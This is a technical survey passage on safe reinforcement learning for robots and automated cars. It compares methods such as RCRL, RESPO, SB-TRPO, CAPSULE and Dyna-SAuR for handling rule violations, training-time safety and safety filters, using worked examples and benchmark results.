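If the starting state is feasible, RCRL maximises return subject to V_h(s) ≤ 0. If it isn't, RCRL ignores reward and minimises V_h(s).

The robot doesn't know in advance which states are feasible, so a neural network assigns each state its own Lagrange multiplier, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues. In an infeasible state, the multiplier rises to a ceiling the designer sets, at which point the reward has little effect on the policy. Yu and colleagues show that this gives the intended policy as the ceiling approaches infinity. They also prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy for a finite problem in which each action always has the same effect.

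In one test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that lay partly outside the allowed height range of 0.5 to 1.5. RCRL learned to track the part of the circle inside the range and never left that range. A competing method with a hand-designed safety function also obeyed the limits, but by flying only horizontally.

### Endless small violations

Minimising the worst violation can leave a robot breaking a rule forever. Suppose a car is standing half a metre over the edge of a sidewalk, and to get back to the road it must first go round a post, which takes it 0.8 metres over the edge for two steps. The car would stay where it is, because going back would raise its worst violation from 0.5 to 0.8 metres.

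| Option | Breach at each step | Worst breach | Discounted total, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, … | 0.5 | 50 |
| Leave | 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0, … | 0.8 | 1.6 |

RCRL stays on the sidewalk, and removing the post doesn't solve the problem. If the car can leave without going any further over the edge, its worst breach is 0.5 metres whether it stays or leaves, because the current breach counts too. RCRL therefore rates the two options equally.

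Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, raise this objection and minimise the discounted total of violations instead, so a controller trained with their method, RESPO, leaves the sidewalk. They compared RESPO with RCRL on a simulated object that moves along a line with limited acceleration, where the cost is 1 whenever its position or speed is outside a limit. Starting from a state that was safe but not feasible, RESPO brought the object back into the feasible set and RCRL didn't. A cost of 0 or 1 is the hardest case for RCRL, because every infeasible state then has the same worst violation.

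Minimising the total cost also has a weakness, because it can allow a single severe violation. If leaving the sidewalk meant a single step with a cost of 40, RESPO would still leave, because 40 is less than 50. That would be reasonable if the cost measured inconvenience to pedestrians, but not if a cost of 40 meant hitting one. *FAITH* would stay, because it minimises peak harm.

### The RESPO objective

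RCRL assumes that each action has a certain effect, so a state is either feasible or not. With random effects, RESPO uses a probability. Let φ*(s) be the chance of at least one future violation from state s under the safest policy, meaning the one with the lowest expected total cost. RESPO aims to

maximise E[ V(s) · (1 − φ*(s)) − V_c(s) · φ*(s) ]

Here V(s) is the expected return from state s, V_c(s) is the expected discounted cost, and the average is over starting states. A constraint also requires V_c(s) to be zero "with probability 1 − φ*(s)". The robot maximises return without any violation if φ* is 0, and minimises only cost if φ* is 1.

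Between 0 and 1, the formula is a weighted sum. Suppose that even the safest policy has a 10% chance of a violation with a cost of 1, and that a riskier policy has a 20% chance but scores 5 more points. The riskier policy gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and loses 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the formula alone ranks it higher. The constraint has to prevent this through a multiplier λ, which must exceed about 50 in this example. With a limit of zero, λ can only rise, so the safer policy eventually ranks higher if λ's ceiling is high enough.

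The robot learns a discounted estimate of φ* from experience, so distant violations count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen 100 steps from now has an estimate of 0.37, so the reward keeps 63% of its weight.

Ganai and colleagues prove that if some policy can reach the feasible set in a finite number of steps, the best policy under RESPO reaches it too, as long as the discount factor γ is close enough to 1 and the outcome of each action is certain. The discount factor matters in the sidewalk example, where staying has the lower total if γ is below about 0.61. The proof also assumes that if a robot never re-enters the feasible set, the time between its violations is bounded. This holds in a finite problem, but in a continuous one the gaps between violations could keep growing.

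The experiments covered six simulated tasks, with five training runs of 9 million steps each. On a running task, RESPO had no violations and the highest return of the safety methods. On a task where a point robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, RCRL had a slightly higher return than RESPO but over three times as many violations. PPO-Lagrangian had a higher return than RESPO on a task where a drone flies in a circle, but it had several times as many violations.

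Both parts of the method seem to matter. Keeping the learned probability but going back to minimising the worst violation led to very high total violations. PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of zero had few violations, but its return was close to zero. RESPO is also sensitive to how fast it learns φ*. Learning it ten times faster or slower roughly halved the return, and a hundredfold change brought the return close to zero. If the estimate adapts too quickly, it describes the current policy instead of the safest one, which is the mistake in the half-braking example.

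### Avoiding a violation and recovering from one

Later methods still focus on avoiding violations. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot entirely on recorded data, so it breaks no rules while learning. Its method, FOCAL, estimates the feasible set from the recordings. It then trains the robot to seek reward in feasible states and to reduce its worst violation in infeasible ones, while staying close to the recorded actions.

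FOCAL sets h to −1 in a safe state and 25 in an unsafe one. Once the robot is in an unsafe state, the worst violation from there is 25 whatever it does next, so the safety estimate can't help it get out. The robot can then only imitate the recordings.

CCPO defines a state's risk as s + γ(1 − s) · (expected risk of the next state), where s runs from 0 for a safe state towards 1 for a severe violation. As s approaches 1, the next state has almost no effect on the result. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is more useful for avoiding violations than for recovering from them. RESPO's objective is better when a violation has already happened, such as when a car is on the sidewalk.

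Of eight methods tested on 26 benchmark tasks, only FOCAL and FISOR, an earlier method of the same type, kept average cost within the limit on every task. On the nine driving tasks, the two scored about the same (0.35 for FOCAL and 0.36 for FISOR on a common scale), but FOCAL used 70% of the allowed cost on average and FISOR used 25%. FOCAL runs much faster, taking 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps of a walking task, while FISOR took 18. The benchmark allows an average cost of 5 or 10 per episode, so staying within the limit does not show that a method avoided violations.

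### SB-TRPO and the fraction β

Wagner and colleagues don't estimate a feasible set. Where CPO's recovery step takes the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, SB-TRPO requires only a fraction β of that reduction and uses the remaining freedom to earn reward. If π_k is the current policy and c*_k is the lowest expected cost of any policy in the trust region, the next policy should

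maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_k) − β · (J_c(π_k) − c*_k)

Suppose the current policy has a cost of 10 and the lowest cost the next policy can reach is 6. With β = 0.75, SB-TRPO picks the policy with the highest return among those within reach that have a cost of at most 7. With β = 1, the cost must fall to 6, as in CPO.

Insisting on the largest reduction in violations can trap a robot, as a two-state example shows. In the first state, the robot can stop or go on to the second, and only going on earns a reward. In the second state, it can act safely or break a rule. Let x be the probability that it goes on, and y the probability that it then breaks the rule. Without discounting, its return is x and its expected cost is xy. The best policy always goes on and always acts safely.

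CPO can reduce xy by lowering either probability, and the fastest way is to lower both. Suppose x and y both start at 0.5, and one update can move the pair a distance of at most 0.1.

| | x | y | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| After a CPO recovery step | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| After an SB-TRPO step, β = 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

SB-TRPO makes the second state safer without visiting it less often, and its next update raises x to about 0.52.

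CPO measures the size of an update in a way that never lets a probability fall to exactly zero, so y stays positive, the cost stays above the limit of zero, and CPO stays in recovery. Raising x during recovery never helps, because leaving x alone gives a lower cost and a smaller update. A robot that starts with x = 0.5 can therefore never earn more than half the best return. This argument applies to an exact version of CPO. Real implementations estimate the cost, and the estimate may be zero when the true cost is not.

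### What the two theorems guarantee

The convergence theorem applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, and assumes that the algorithm solves every update exactly. For any β above 0 and up to 1, the expected cost converges to the lowest that any policy can achieve. If β is also below 1, the return converges to the highest among the policies with that lowest cost. Minimizing violations therefore takes priority over return, even when some violation is unavoidable.

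In the proof, the cost never rises between updates, so it must converge. If its limit were above the minimum, a blend of the current policy with a lower-cost one would lie within the trust region, and achieving even a fraction of the available reduction would push the cost below that limit. A similar argument works for the return, because keeping β below 1 ensures that each update can blend in some of the highest-return policy among those with the lowest cost. The theorem doesn't establish how many updates this takes.

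The updates can't be solved exactly for a neural network, so the practical version computes the step that most improves the return and the step that most reduces the cost. It then combines them, using just enough of the cost step to achieve the required reduction.

Suppose the road is blocked, the detour is open, and an update can change the probability of taking the sidewalk by up to 0.1. The cost step lowers expected violation by 0.2 seconds, and the reward step raises it by 0.2 seconds. With β = 0.75, a mix of the two must lower it by 0.15 seconds, which requires seven parts cost step to one part reward step. This mix lowers the probability of taking the sidewalk by 0.075 and the return by about 5 points.

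For this version, Wagner and colleagues prove only that a small enough step reduces the cost whenever the cost responds to changes in the policy. Such a step also doesn't reduce the return, provided that the cost step itself doesn't. On the blocked road, the cost step does reduce the return, so the second guarantee doesn't apply. The proof assumes exact gradients and doesn't show where training ends.

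CCPO has a stronger guarantee for a single update. When the reward direction and the safety direction conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other and combines what is left. With exact gradients, a small enough step then increases return and reduces risk. If the two directions are almost exactly opposite, as on the blocked road, almost nothing is left, so CCPO follows the safety direction alone.

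On four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, CCPO had violation rates between 0.3% and 4.9%, compared with 4.8% to 50% for CPO. When a car had to reach a goal, CCPO had a lower violation rate than CPO (0.5% against 47%) and a higher return (28.6 against 12.7). With a racing car, CCPO again had a lower violation rate (4.5% against 26%), but its return was also lower (13.9 against 17.7).

### SB-TRPO on Safety-Gymnasium

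Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven tasks, giving each of the ten a cost limit of zero. They trained each method five times for 20 million steps. The table shows return, cost per episode and the share of episodes without a violation for SB-TRPO and three of the others.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, drive in a circle | 7.5 / 0.28 / 99% | 0.96 / 0.98 / 99% | 13 / 18 / 81% | 7.6 / 11 / 94% |
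| Point robot, push a box | 0.43 / 8.0 / 79% | −1.6 / 5.8 / 77% | −0.65 / 9.3 / 78% | 0.30 / 15 / 78% |
| Car, push a box | 0.53 / 14 / 71% | −1.4 / 4.2 / 93% | −0.21 / 6.3 / 89% | 0.38 / 28 / 76% |
| Point robot, reach a goal | 2.4 / 18 / 68% | −1.5 / 9.3 / 86% | 0.11 / 17 / 79% | 0.05 / 36 / 64% |
| Car, reach a goal | 2.1 / 18 / 66% | −0.89 / 13 / 82% | 0.29 / 16 / 75% | 0.73 / 40 / 52% |
| Hopper, speed limit | 860 / 0.0003 / 100% | 880 / 0 / 100% | 160 / 2.1 / 60% | 110 / 0.03 / 98% |
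| Swimmer, speed limit | 49 / 0.87 / 98% | −3.8 / 0.02 / 99% | 21 / 6.3 / 33% | 110 / 0.22 / 88% |

SB-TRPO is the only one of the four with a positive return on every task and no violation in at least 66% of episodes. But CPO has a lower average cost on every task except driving in a circle, so a strict "violations first" ranking would put it ahead on six of the seven tasks. Some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

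The practical version falls short of the theorem on the goal tasks. The point robot broke a rule in 32% of episodes and had an average cost of 18, so episodes with a violation averaged about 56 unsafe steps. Wagner and colleagues attribute the violations partly to noisy estimates and to a cost that appears only when the robot touches something. They recommend separate safeguards when the robot goes into use.

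In theory, every β below 1 leads to the same final policy, but in the tests, values between 0.6 and 0.9 led to different policies. A higher β gave fewer violations and less reward, so β acts much like a penalty weight when training time is limited. More training may help, since the policy for a button-pressing task was still improving on both violations and reward after more than twice the usual number of steps.

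Videos of the trained robots suggest how CPO kept its costs low. In the circle task, its car moved back and forth near the centre. In the goal task, the car avoided the area containing the goal and the hazards, and the swimming robot sometimes stayed still or went backwards. The goal tasks reward progress towards the goal and count contact with hazards as cost, so a robot that stood still at a starting point clear of hazards would score about zero on both. Those scores are better than CPO's on both measures, and they would also rank above SB-TRPO's if violations were compared first.

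### Making the car arrive

On the blocked road with the detour closed, the car also commits the fewest violations by standing still. It can wait in its starting state forever, so that state is in the feasible set, and RCRL and RESPO would both rule out the sidewalk and the oncoming lane. SB-TRPO's convergence theorem implies that it would end up waiting too, and a better learning algorithm would only make the car wait more reliably.

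The designer therefore has to require arrival separately. One way is to use SB-TRPO's theorem, which holds whatever the cost and reward stand for. Let the cost be 1 if the episode ends before the car arrives and 0 otherwise, and let the reward be minus the seconds of violation. Under the theorem, the car first learns to arrive as reliably as possible, and then to do so with the fewest violations. It takes the detour when that is open and the sidewalk when it isn't, as under "task first". How well this would work in practice is unknown, because Wagner and colleagues put rule violations first in all their experiments.

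To choose the oncoming lane over the sidewalk, the car needs more than two levels. Lexicographic reinforcement learning applies a strict ranking to the expected values of several aims. Ganai and colleagues rank several rules by placing one RESPO objective inside another. With rule 1 above rule 2, and leaving out the soft rule that they also include, the robot minimises the average of

[ (−V + λ₂V₂)(1 − p₂) + V₂p₂ + λ₁V₁ ] · (1 − p₁) + V₁p₁

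V₁ and V₂ are the expected costs for rules 1 and 2, and p₁ and p₂ are the estimated chances that breaking each rule is unavoidable. If p₁ is 1, the robot breaks rule 1 as little as possible and ignores rule 2 and reward. If p₁ is 0 and p₂ is 1, it keeps rule 1, breaks rule 2 as little as possible and ignores reward. It pursues reward fully only when p₁ and p₂ are both 0.

They tried this on two simulated drones that had to pass through a narrow tunnel one at a time. Avoiding the walls ranked above staying more than 0.5 metres apart, and a soft rule asked the drones to stay within 0.8 metres of each other. The drones reached their goals without touching a wall. They briefly broke the minimum-distance rule, and broke the soft rule while one waited for the other. With three methods that didn't rank the rules, the drones hit the wall. This is a single demonstration, and the convergence proof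 covers only the version with one cost.

On the blocked road, rule 1 could be "arrive in time" and rule 2 "stay in your lane and off the sidewalk". With the detour closed, the car can keep either rule but not both. If p₁ and p₂ are each based on the safest policy for that rule alone, both are 0. Under the formula, the car must then keep both rules, and the outcome depends on which multiplier grows faster. For the ranking to work, p₂ must be based on the safest policy for rule 2 among those that arrive in time.

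Exact ranking also causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the sidewalk always gets the car to its address, while the oncoming lane fails on 2% of trips because the traffic never clears. With arrival ranked first, the car takes the sidewalk every time, and the rule against driving there has no effect. Learned estimates make this worse because two estimated probabilities are almost never equal, so nearly every choice would depend on the top aim alone. The designer can treat any policy within, say, 5 percentage points of the best arrival rate as tied. The car then uses the oncoming lane, but it would also give up as many as 5 arrivals in 100 to spend a fraction of a second less on the sidewalk.

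## Limiting violations during training

A robot can break rules thousands of times during training even if its final policy almost never does. The convergence theorem for SB-TRPO doesn't limit violations before the policy converges. Mani and colleagues' simulated hand dropped its pen 4,797 times during training, even with a warning network.

With a real robot hand, putting the pen back after every drop would take someone 40 hours in total, at half a minute each time. Collisions are a worse problem for a robot that learns near people, because good behaviour later doesn't undo an early collision. Both problems remain even if the robot learns in simulation first and only adjusts its policy on hardware.

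Cumulative training violations are the total rule-breaking across all training episodes. Experimenters usually count failures or unsafe steps. Theorists mostly work with a constrained MDP, which allows cost up to a limit, so they add up how far each episode's policy exceeds that limit.

### Excesses that cancel out

There are two ways to do this sum. Let J_c(π_k) be the expected cost of the policy in episode k, and d the limit. The signed total lets an episode below the limit make up for one above it:

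max{ 0, Σ (J_c(π_k) − d) }

The sum of excesses counts only the episodes above the limit:

Σ max{ 0, J_c(π_k) − d }

Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps and training lasts two episodes.

| Episode | Expected cost | Signed difference | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | +5 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | −5 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | 5 |

The signed total is zero although the first policy broke the limit. The same happens to the car on the blocked road when its multiplier swings between 32 and 33, making it alternate between the sidewalk and the detour. Over 100 trips, its signed total is zero and its sum of excesses is 50 seconds. A signed total is suitable for measuring wear on a part, but not for collisions.

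Both measures ignore violations within the budget. With a limit of zero they agree, because no episode can be below the limit.

### Guarantees with and without a safe starting policy

*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) studies a robot whose safety limits aren't known in advance, such as a car in a foreign country with unfamiliar traffic laws. At each step the robot gets a noisy reading of the threshold it has to meet. The paper's algorithm, SPOT, estimates the threshold by averaging the readings over a window of recent episodes, which grows during training. A pessimistic version then makes the estimate stricter by a margin for uncertainty, and an optimistic version makes it looser by the same margin.

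They prove that regret and the signed total of violations both grow no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes. Regret is the total return the robot loses by not using the best acceptable policy from the start. If the signed total is 100 after 10,000 episodes, growth at this rate would bring it to 1,000 after a million. The average per episode would fall from 0.01 to 0.001, but the total can keep rising throughout training.

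SPOT starts by acting at random, so it needs no safe starting policy, but it assumes that some policy meets the thresholds with a margin. Zuo and He conclude that the pessimistic version violates less and loses more return. Their theorems give only upper bounds, which grow at the same rate for both versions, so they don't establish the difference in violations.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, ask how many training episodes a robot needs to find a good policy. They consider two goals. Under the relaxed goal, the policy's return must be within ε of the best possible, and its cost may exceed the limit by up to ε. Under the strict goal, the return must be just as close, but the cost may not exceed the limit at all. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the required number of episodes grows as

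- S·A·H³ / ε² for the relaxed goal;
- S·A·H⁵ / (ε²ζ²) for the strict goal.

Here ζ is the gap between the limit and the lowest cost any policy can achieve. In a small problem with 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps per episode, ε = 1 and ζ = 2, the relaxed goal takes 4 million episodes and the strict goal 400 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The relaxed figure matches the known minimum for learning with no safety limit, so the limit adds almost no training time if a small excess is tolerated.

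The strict guarantee applies to the policy that the algorithm returns, which is a random mixture of all the policies from training. An equal mixture of two policies with costs of 30 and 20 has an average cost of 25, so it meets a limit of 25 even though the first policy exceeds it. To keep the average within the limit, the algorithm aims below it by ζε/2H, which is 0.05 in the example. At that margin, it takes 100 later episodes to offset an early excess of 5. Liu and colleagues mention the stricter measure, which adds up only the excesses, but their bounds use the signed total. Their algorithm needs no safe starting policy, but it requires ζ as an input, which a designer may not know.

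*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, October 2026) uses the sum of excesses. It assumes that the designer has a fallback policy whose cost is known and below the limit. Before each episode, the algorithm computes the highest cost that a new candidate policy could have, given the data so far. If that cost exceeds the limit, the algorithm chooses at random between the candidate and the fallback, with odds that keep the average cost at the limit.

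Suppose the limit is an average of 25 violations, the fallback averages 5, and the candidate might average as many as 45. The robot runs the fallback with probability (45 − 25) / (45 − 5) = ½, so the overall average is at most ½ · 45 + ½ · 5 = 25. As the robot gathers data, the estimate of 45 falls and the robot runs the candidate more often.

With high probability, no policy exceeds the limit in any episode, but this counts the random choice as part of the policy. In an episode where the candidate is chosen, the expected cost may still be 45, so "zero constraint violation" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds.

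If the designer has a fallback but doesn't know its cost, the algorithm first runs the fallback until it has measured the cost well enough, and the guarantee still holds. If the designer has no fallback, the algorithm finds one in an initial estimation phase. It tries out policies until their average cost is clearly below the limit, then uses a random mixture of them as the fallback. All the violations occur in this phase, and their total has an upper bound that doesn't grow with the length of training.

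That constant can be very large. In the small problem above, with one rule, the bound on the length of the estimation phase is on the order of H⁴S²A/ζ², or 2 billion episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Any of those episodes may exceed the limit. The bound is for the worst case, and the phase may be much shorter in practice.

| Result | Safe starting policy | Violations during training |
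|---|---|---|
| Zuo and He | Not needed | Signed total grows with the square root of the number of episodes |
| Liu and colleagues, strict goal | Not needed, but ζ must be known | Signed total is zero by the end |
| Li and colleagues, with a fallback | Needed | No excess in any episode |
| Li and colleagues, without a fallback | Not needed, but one must exist | All excesses fall in the estimation phase |

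All these guarantees hold with high probability and apply only to problems with finitely many states and actions. None covers a limit of zero, because they require a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and costs cannot be negative.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea to continuous motion. The method, SBSRL, keeps a set of possible models of how the robot moves. A policy may run on the robot only if its predicted cost stays within a slightly tightened limit in every model. Each policy must also visit states where the predictions are uncertain enough for SBSRL to learn something, and SBSRL stops exploring when no safe policy does.

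In simulations of swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout training. When the researchers checked policies only against the average model, the robot broke the limit on both tasks. The proof assumes that the designer already knows enough to certify one safe policy. The researchers argue that safe exploration is impossible otherwise, because nobody could guarantee that the first policy the robot tries is safe.

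### Checking each action before the robot takes it

A safety filter checks single actions instead of whole policies. At every step:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A model predicts the next state.
3. The filter tests whether that state meets a safety condition.
4. If it does, the robot takes the proposed action. If it doesn't, the filter finds the nearest action that passes the test, and the robot takes that one.

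The filter has to keep the car in the feasible set. Checking only that the next state breaks no rule isn't enough, because a car that is breaking no rule may already be going too fast to stop in time.

A barrier function does this with a number B(s) that is zero or more in the states where the robot should stay. The filter accepts an action only if

B(s′) ≥ (1 − α) · B(s)

where s′ is the next state and α is a fraction between 0 and 1. B can then shrink by at most a fraction α per step, so it never becomes negative. Suppose a slow vehicle can stop at once, B is its distance from a line, and α is 0.2. At 10 metres from the line, it may move at most 2 metres closer in the next step, so the filter cuts a proposed move of 5 metres to 2. The limit is 1.6 metres in the following step and 1.28 in the one after. For the braking car in the previous section, B could be the distance to the obstacle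 minus the stopping distance, v²/10.

Filters of this kind traditionally rely on known equations of motion. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) learns them from a million recorded transitions. In its model, the predicted change of state varies linearly with the action, so the nearest safe action is quick to compute.

A learned model makes errors, so the filter adds an uncertainty margin. If the predicted position in the example could be wrong by 0.6 metres, the filter allows the vehicle to move only 1.4 metres instead of 2.

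The formula in the *CAPSULE* paper subtracts the margin from the predicted state, which makes the filter more cautious when a distance must stay large but less cautious when a speed must stay small. Suppose the limit is 3 metres per second, the predicted speed is 3.1 and the margin is 0.3. A cautious filter would add the margin, get 3.4 and reject the action. Taken literally, the formula gives 2.8, so the filter would accept it. This matters because the paper's own tests include speed limits. The margin is also based only on the average noise that several models predict. It doesn't account for how much the models disagree, which is the usual sign that the robot is in an unfamiliar situation.

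### When no safe action exists

Sometimes no action passes the test. Narava and colleagues then let the filter relax the condition by an amount called slack. The filter chooses the correction a and the slack e that minimise

a² + k·e²

where k is a large number.

Suppose the slow vehicle is already 1 metre over the line, so B is −1. With α = 0.2, the condition requires B to rise to −0.8, so the vehicle must move back 0.2 metres. If it can move only 0.1 metres per step, the filter uses a slack of 0.1 and moves it back that far.

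Squared penalties always allow a small breach, even when a safe action exists, so Narava and colleagues are not quite right that the slack is zero in that case. For example, when the filter has to cut a move from 5 metres to 2 and k is 1,000, the best solution lets the vehicle go about 3 millimetres too far.

A bigger weakness is that the filter looks only one step ahead. Take the car that had to move from 0.5 to 0.8 metres over the edge of a sidewalk to get round a post. Staying put needs a slack of 0.1 and setting off needs 0.4, so the filter keeps the car on the sidewalk forever.

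A learned recovery policy, which is a second policy trained only to avoid or end violations, can account for violations further ahead. It takes full control when the predicted danger passes a threshold. Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, is a well-known example. A recovery policy penalised during training for the total of future violations could learn to go round the post.

Neither device gets the car past the stalled vehicle on the blocked road, because waiting there is always a safe action.

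### CAPSULE on three speed-limit tasks

Narava and colleagues tested CAPSULE on three simulated running robots from Safety-Gymnasium: Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. Each robot earned more reward for running faster and incurred a cost when it exceeded a speed limit. The researchers compared CAPSULE with TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, another method for constrained MDPs, all with a cost limit of zero. They trained each method five times, for a million steps each time.

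| Robot | Violations | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Fewest with CAPSULE, most with TRPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian higher than CAPSULE |
| Walker | Far fewer with CAPSULE | CAPSULE competitive, TRPO-Lagrangian higher |
| HalfCheetah | Fewer with CAPSULE, but many with every method | CAPSULE comparable |

The paper plots violations and returns as curves and gives no totals, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with other work. More importantly, the curves come from ten test episodes run after each policy update. They show that policies at each stage of training broke the limit less often when tested, but not how many violations occurred in total during training.

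CAPSULE also had a million recorded transitions that the other methods didn't. If the robot that produced those recordings broke the speed limit, the comparison doesn't count those violations.

### A filter that avoids the unfamiliar

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, do count failures during training. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, starts from a set of recorded data and a definition of failure, and repeats three steps:

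1. Train several models of the robot's motion on all the data so far. Where the models disagree, the method treats their predictions as uncertain.
2. Train a filter entirely inside these models. The filter earns 1 point for each step that is both safe and certain, and a large penalty when the simulated robot fails or enters uncertain territory.
3. Train the control policy with the filter switched on, both in the models and in the real environment, and add the new real data to the collection.

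More data makes the models certain about more states, so the next filter can allow more actions. The filter divides the possible actions into an allowed and a forbidden part. For a robot with a single motor command between −1 and 1, it might allow only commands of 0.5 or more, so a proposed 0.2 becomes 0.5. A small penalty for strictness makes the filter less likely to forbid more actions than necessary.

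This filter always leaves some action available, even when every action leads to failure. In that case, it delays the failure for as long as possible because it earns a point per step. Any failure ends the episode during training, so the filter isn't trained to choose a mild failure over a severe one.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. In the first, a cart had to carry a balanced pole to a goal at the edge of the permitted area. The second was a safety-constrained version of the Walker, with 17 state variables and 6 motor commands. They compared Dyna-SAuR with three other methods: PPO-Lagrangian; DH-RL, which learns a similar filter by trial and error in the environment; and Infoprop-Dyna, a model-based learner that ignores safety.

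| | Pole on a cart | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Failures during training | At most 1 per run, at least 100 times fewer than any other method | At least 100 times fewer than any other method |
| Return | Highest of the three safe methods | Level with PPO-Lagrangian |
| Return of Infoprop-Dyna | Higher than all three | Higher than all three |

These counts start after the robot has its initial data, so they leave out any failures that happened while that data was being collected. The two methods that couldn't use recorded data got an equal number of uncounted steps in the environment. The counts are still much stronger evidence about training than the *CAPSULE* curves, because they include every failure after this initial phase.

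On the cart task, the researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the compact way of describing allowed actions, the filter never became reliable. Without the penalty for strictness, the filter was still safe, but the return fell. When the filter's training no longer concentrated on situations where it had failed before, the robot had more failures.

Dyna-SAuR has no proof of safety in the real environment. Its filter depends on its models, which can be wrong even in states where they agree.

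### Data, exploration and dependence on the filter

Most of these methods need recorded data or a known safe policy before the robot starts, and collecting the data can itself involve violations. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) needs some demonstrations in which the robot reaches its goal and others in which it deliberately breaks the rules. The method in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2025) learns to predict the cost of the next state from the experience of a robot acting at random, but on hardware a filter should prevent random actions.

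With too little data, the robot may stop exploring. Quessy and colleagues tested a robot on three simulated navigation tasks. In the simplest, steering round a block, the robot earned no reward with fewer than 125 demonstrations. In the second, moving through a narrow passage, it earned none with fewer than 50. In the third, where it controlled its acceleration instead of its speed, it never learned reliably.

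The robot often missed the goal, so its estimate of the safe region shrank. It then explored less and missed the goal more often, which shrank the estimate further. Eventually it classified every move as unsafe and stayed at the start, much like robots that learn under heavy early penalties.

As a remedy, the researchers deleted the latest 25 episodes from memory whenever those episodes had poor returns. The robot could then learn the first task from 25 demonstrations and the third from 125. But deleting an episode also deletes any information it contained about where the rules apply.

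Better data doesn't remove the problem entirely. Dyna-SAuR's return on the Walker levelled off because the region where its predictions were certain grew too slowly in so many dimensions. SBSRL guarantees a nearly optimal return only among policies that the robot can reach through an unbroken series of safe ones. Suppose a robot can stop safely in front of a ditch or jump over it at full speed, but falls in at any speed in between. If it changes its speed only gradually and never accepts a fall, it will never discover the jump.

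A filter can also keep the policy from learning from its mistakes. If the filter limits every move to 2 metres, proposals of 3, 5 and 8 metres all have the same result, so the policy can't learn which was closest to being safe. It may keep proposing 8 metres, which becomes dangerous if the filter fails or an engineer later removes it.

CAPSULE reduces how much the filter has to correct by training another network, the compensator, to reproduce past corrections. If the policy proposes 5 metres and the compensator has learned to subtract 3, the filter doesn't need to change anything. The policy still proposes 5 metres, so it now depends on the compensator instead of the filter. Dyna-SAuR subtracts the size of each correction from the policy's reward, which trains the policy to propose safe actions itself.

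Brahmanage and colleagues avoid most corrections by training a network that converts each output of the policy into a different allowed action, much as a dial marked from 0 to 10 could cover only moves from 0 to 2 metres. Different outputs then have different results, so the policy can learn from all of them. On several benchmarks, the method had less than a tenth as many constraint violations as earlier methods, with similar or better returns. The network sometimes outputs a forbidden action, so they keep an ordinary filter behind it to correct those.

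## Results on robots and automated cars

Most robots in the earlier tests had simple bodies and were tested on only one kind of violation. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a more complicated robot under ten rules at once. The robot is a four-legged Unitree Go2 with an arm on its back and 18 joints. At the start of each ten-second episode, it receives a target position and orientation for its gripper, up to 2.5 metres ahead. It must walk close enough to reach the target and then hold the gripper there. All the tests took place in a simulator with a sixth of Earth's gravity and terrain with rocks, hills and craters.

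The three hard rules are that only the feet may touch anything, the body may not tip past 90 degrees, and no foot may strike the ground with more than 150 newtons of force. The seven soft rules limit walking speed to 0.25 metres per second and restrict joint speeds, torques at the hip and knee, unusual leg postures, stumbling and slipping.

### A chance of losing all later reward

The study enforces these rules with a method from 2024 called Constraints as Terminations. Breaking a rule during training brings a chance δ that the robot loses all reward from that moment on. At each step,

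δ = max over all rules of p · min{ 1, excess / largest recent excess }

where p is 1 for a hard rule and 0.25 for a soft one. The software doesn't have to stop the simulation. It multiplies the reward at that step, and everything the robot can expect afterwards, by 1 − δ. No Lagrange multiplier is needed, and a standard learning algorithm can do the rest.

Suppose the largest recent excess over the speed limit is 0.2 metres per second, and the robot walks at 0.30 when the limit is 0.25. Then δ is 0.25 × 0.05/0.2 = 0.0625. The robot acts 50 times per second, so after a fifth of a second at this speed it keeps 52% of its later reward (0.9375¹⁰). If it exceeds the limit by only 0.002 metres per second, it keeps 98%. Small excesses therefore reduce the reward very little, and the best policy will commit them whenever they gain more reward than they lose. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues describe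 soft rules as strong preferences, not guarantees.

Only the worst violation counts at each step, so a robot that is already speeding gets no further penalty if its feet also slip, as long as the slip is the lesser violation.

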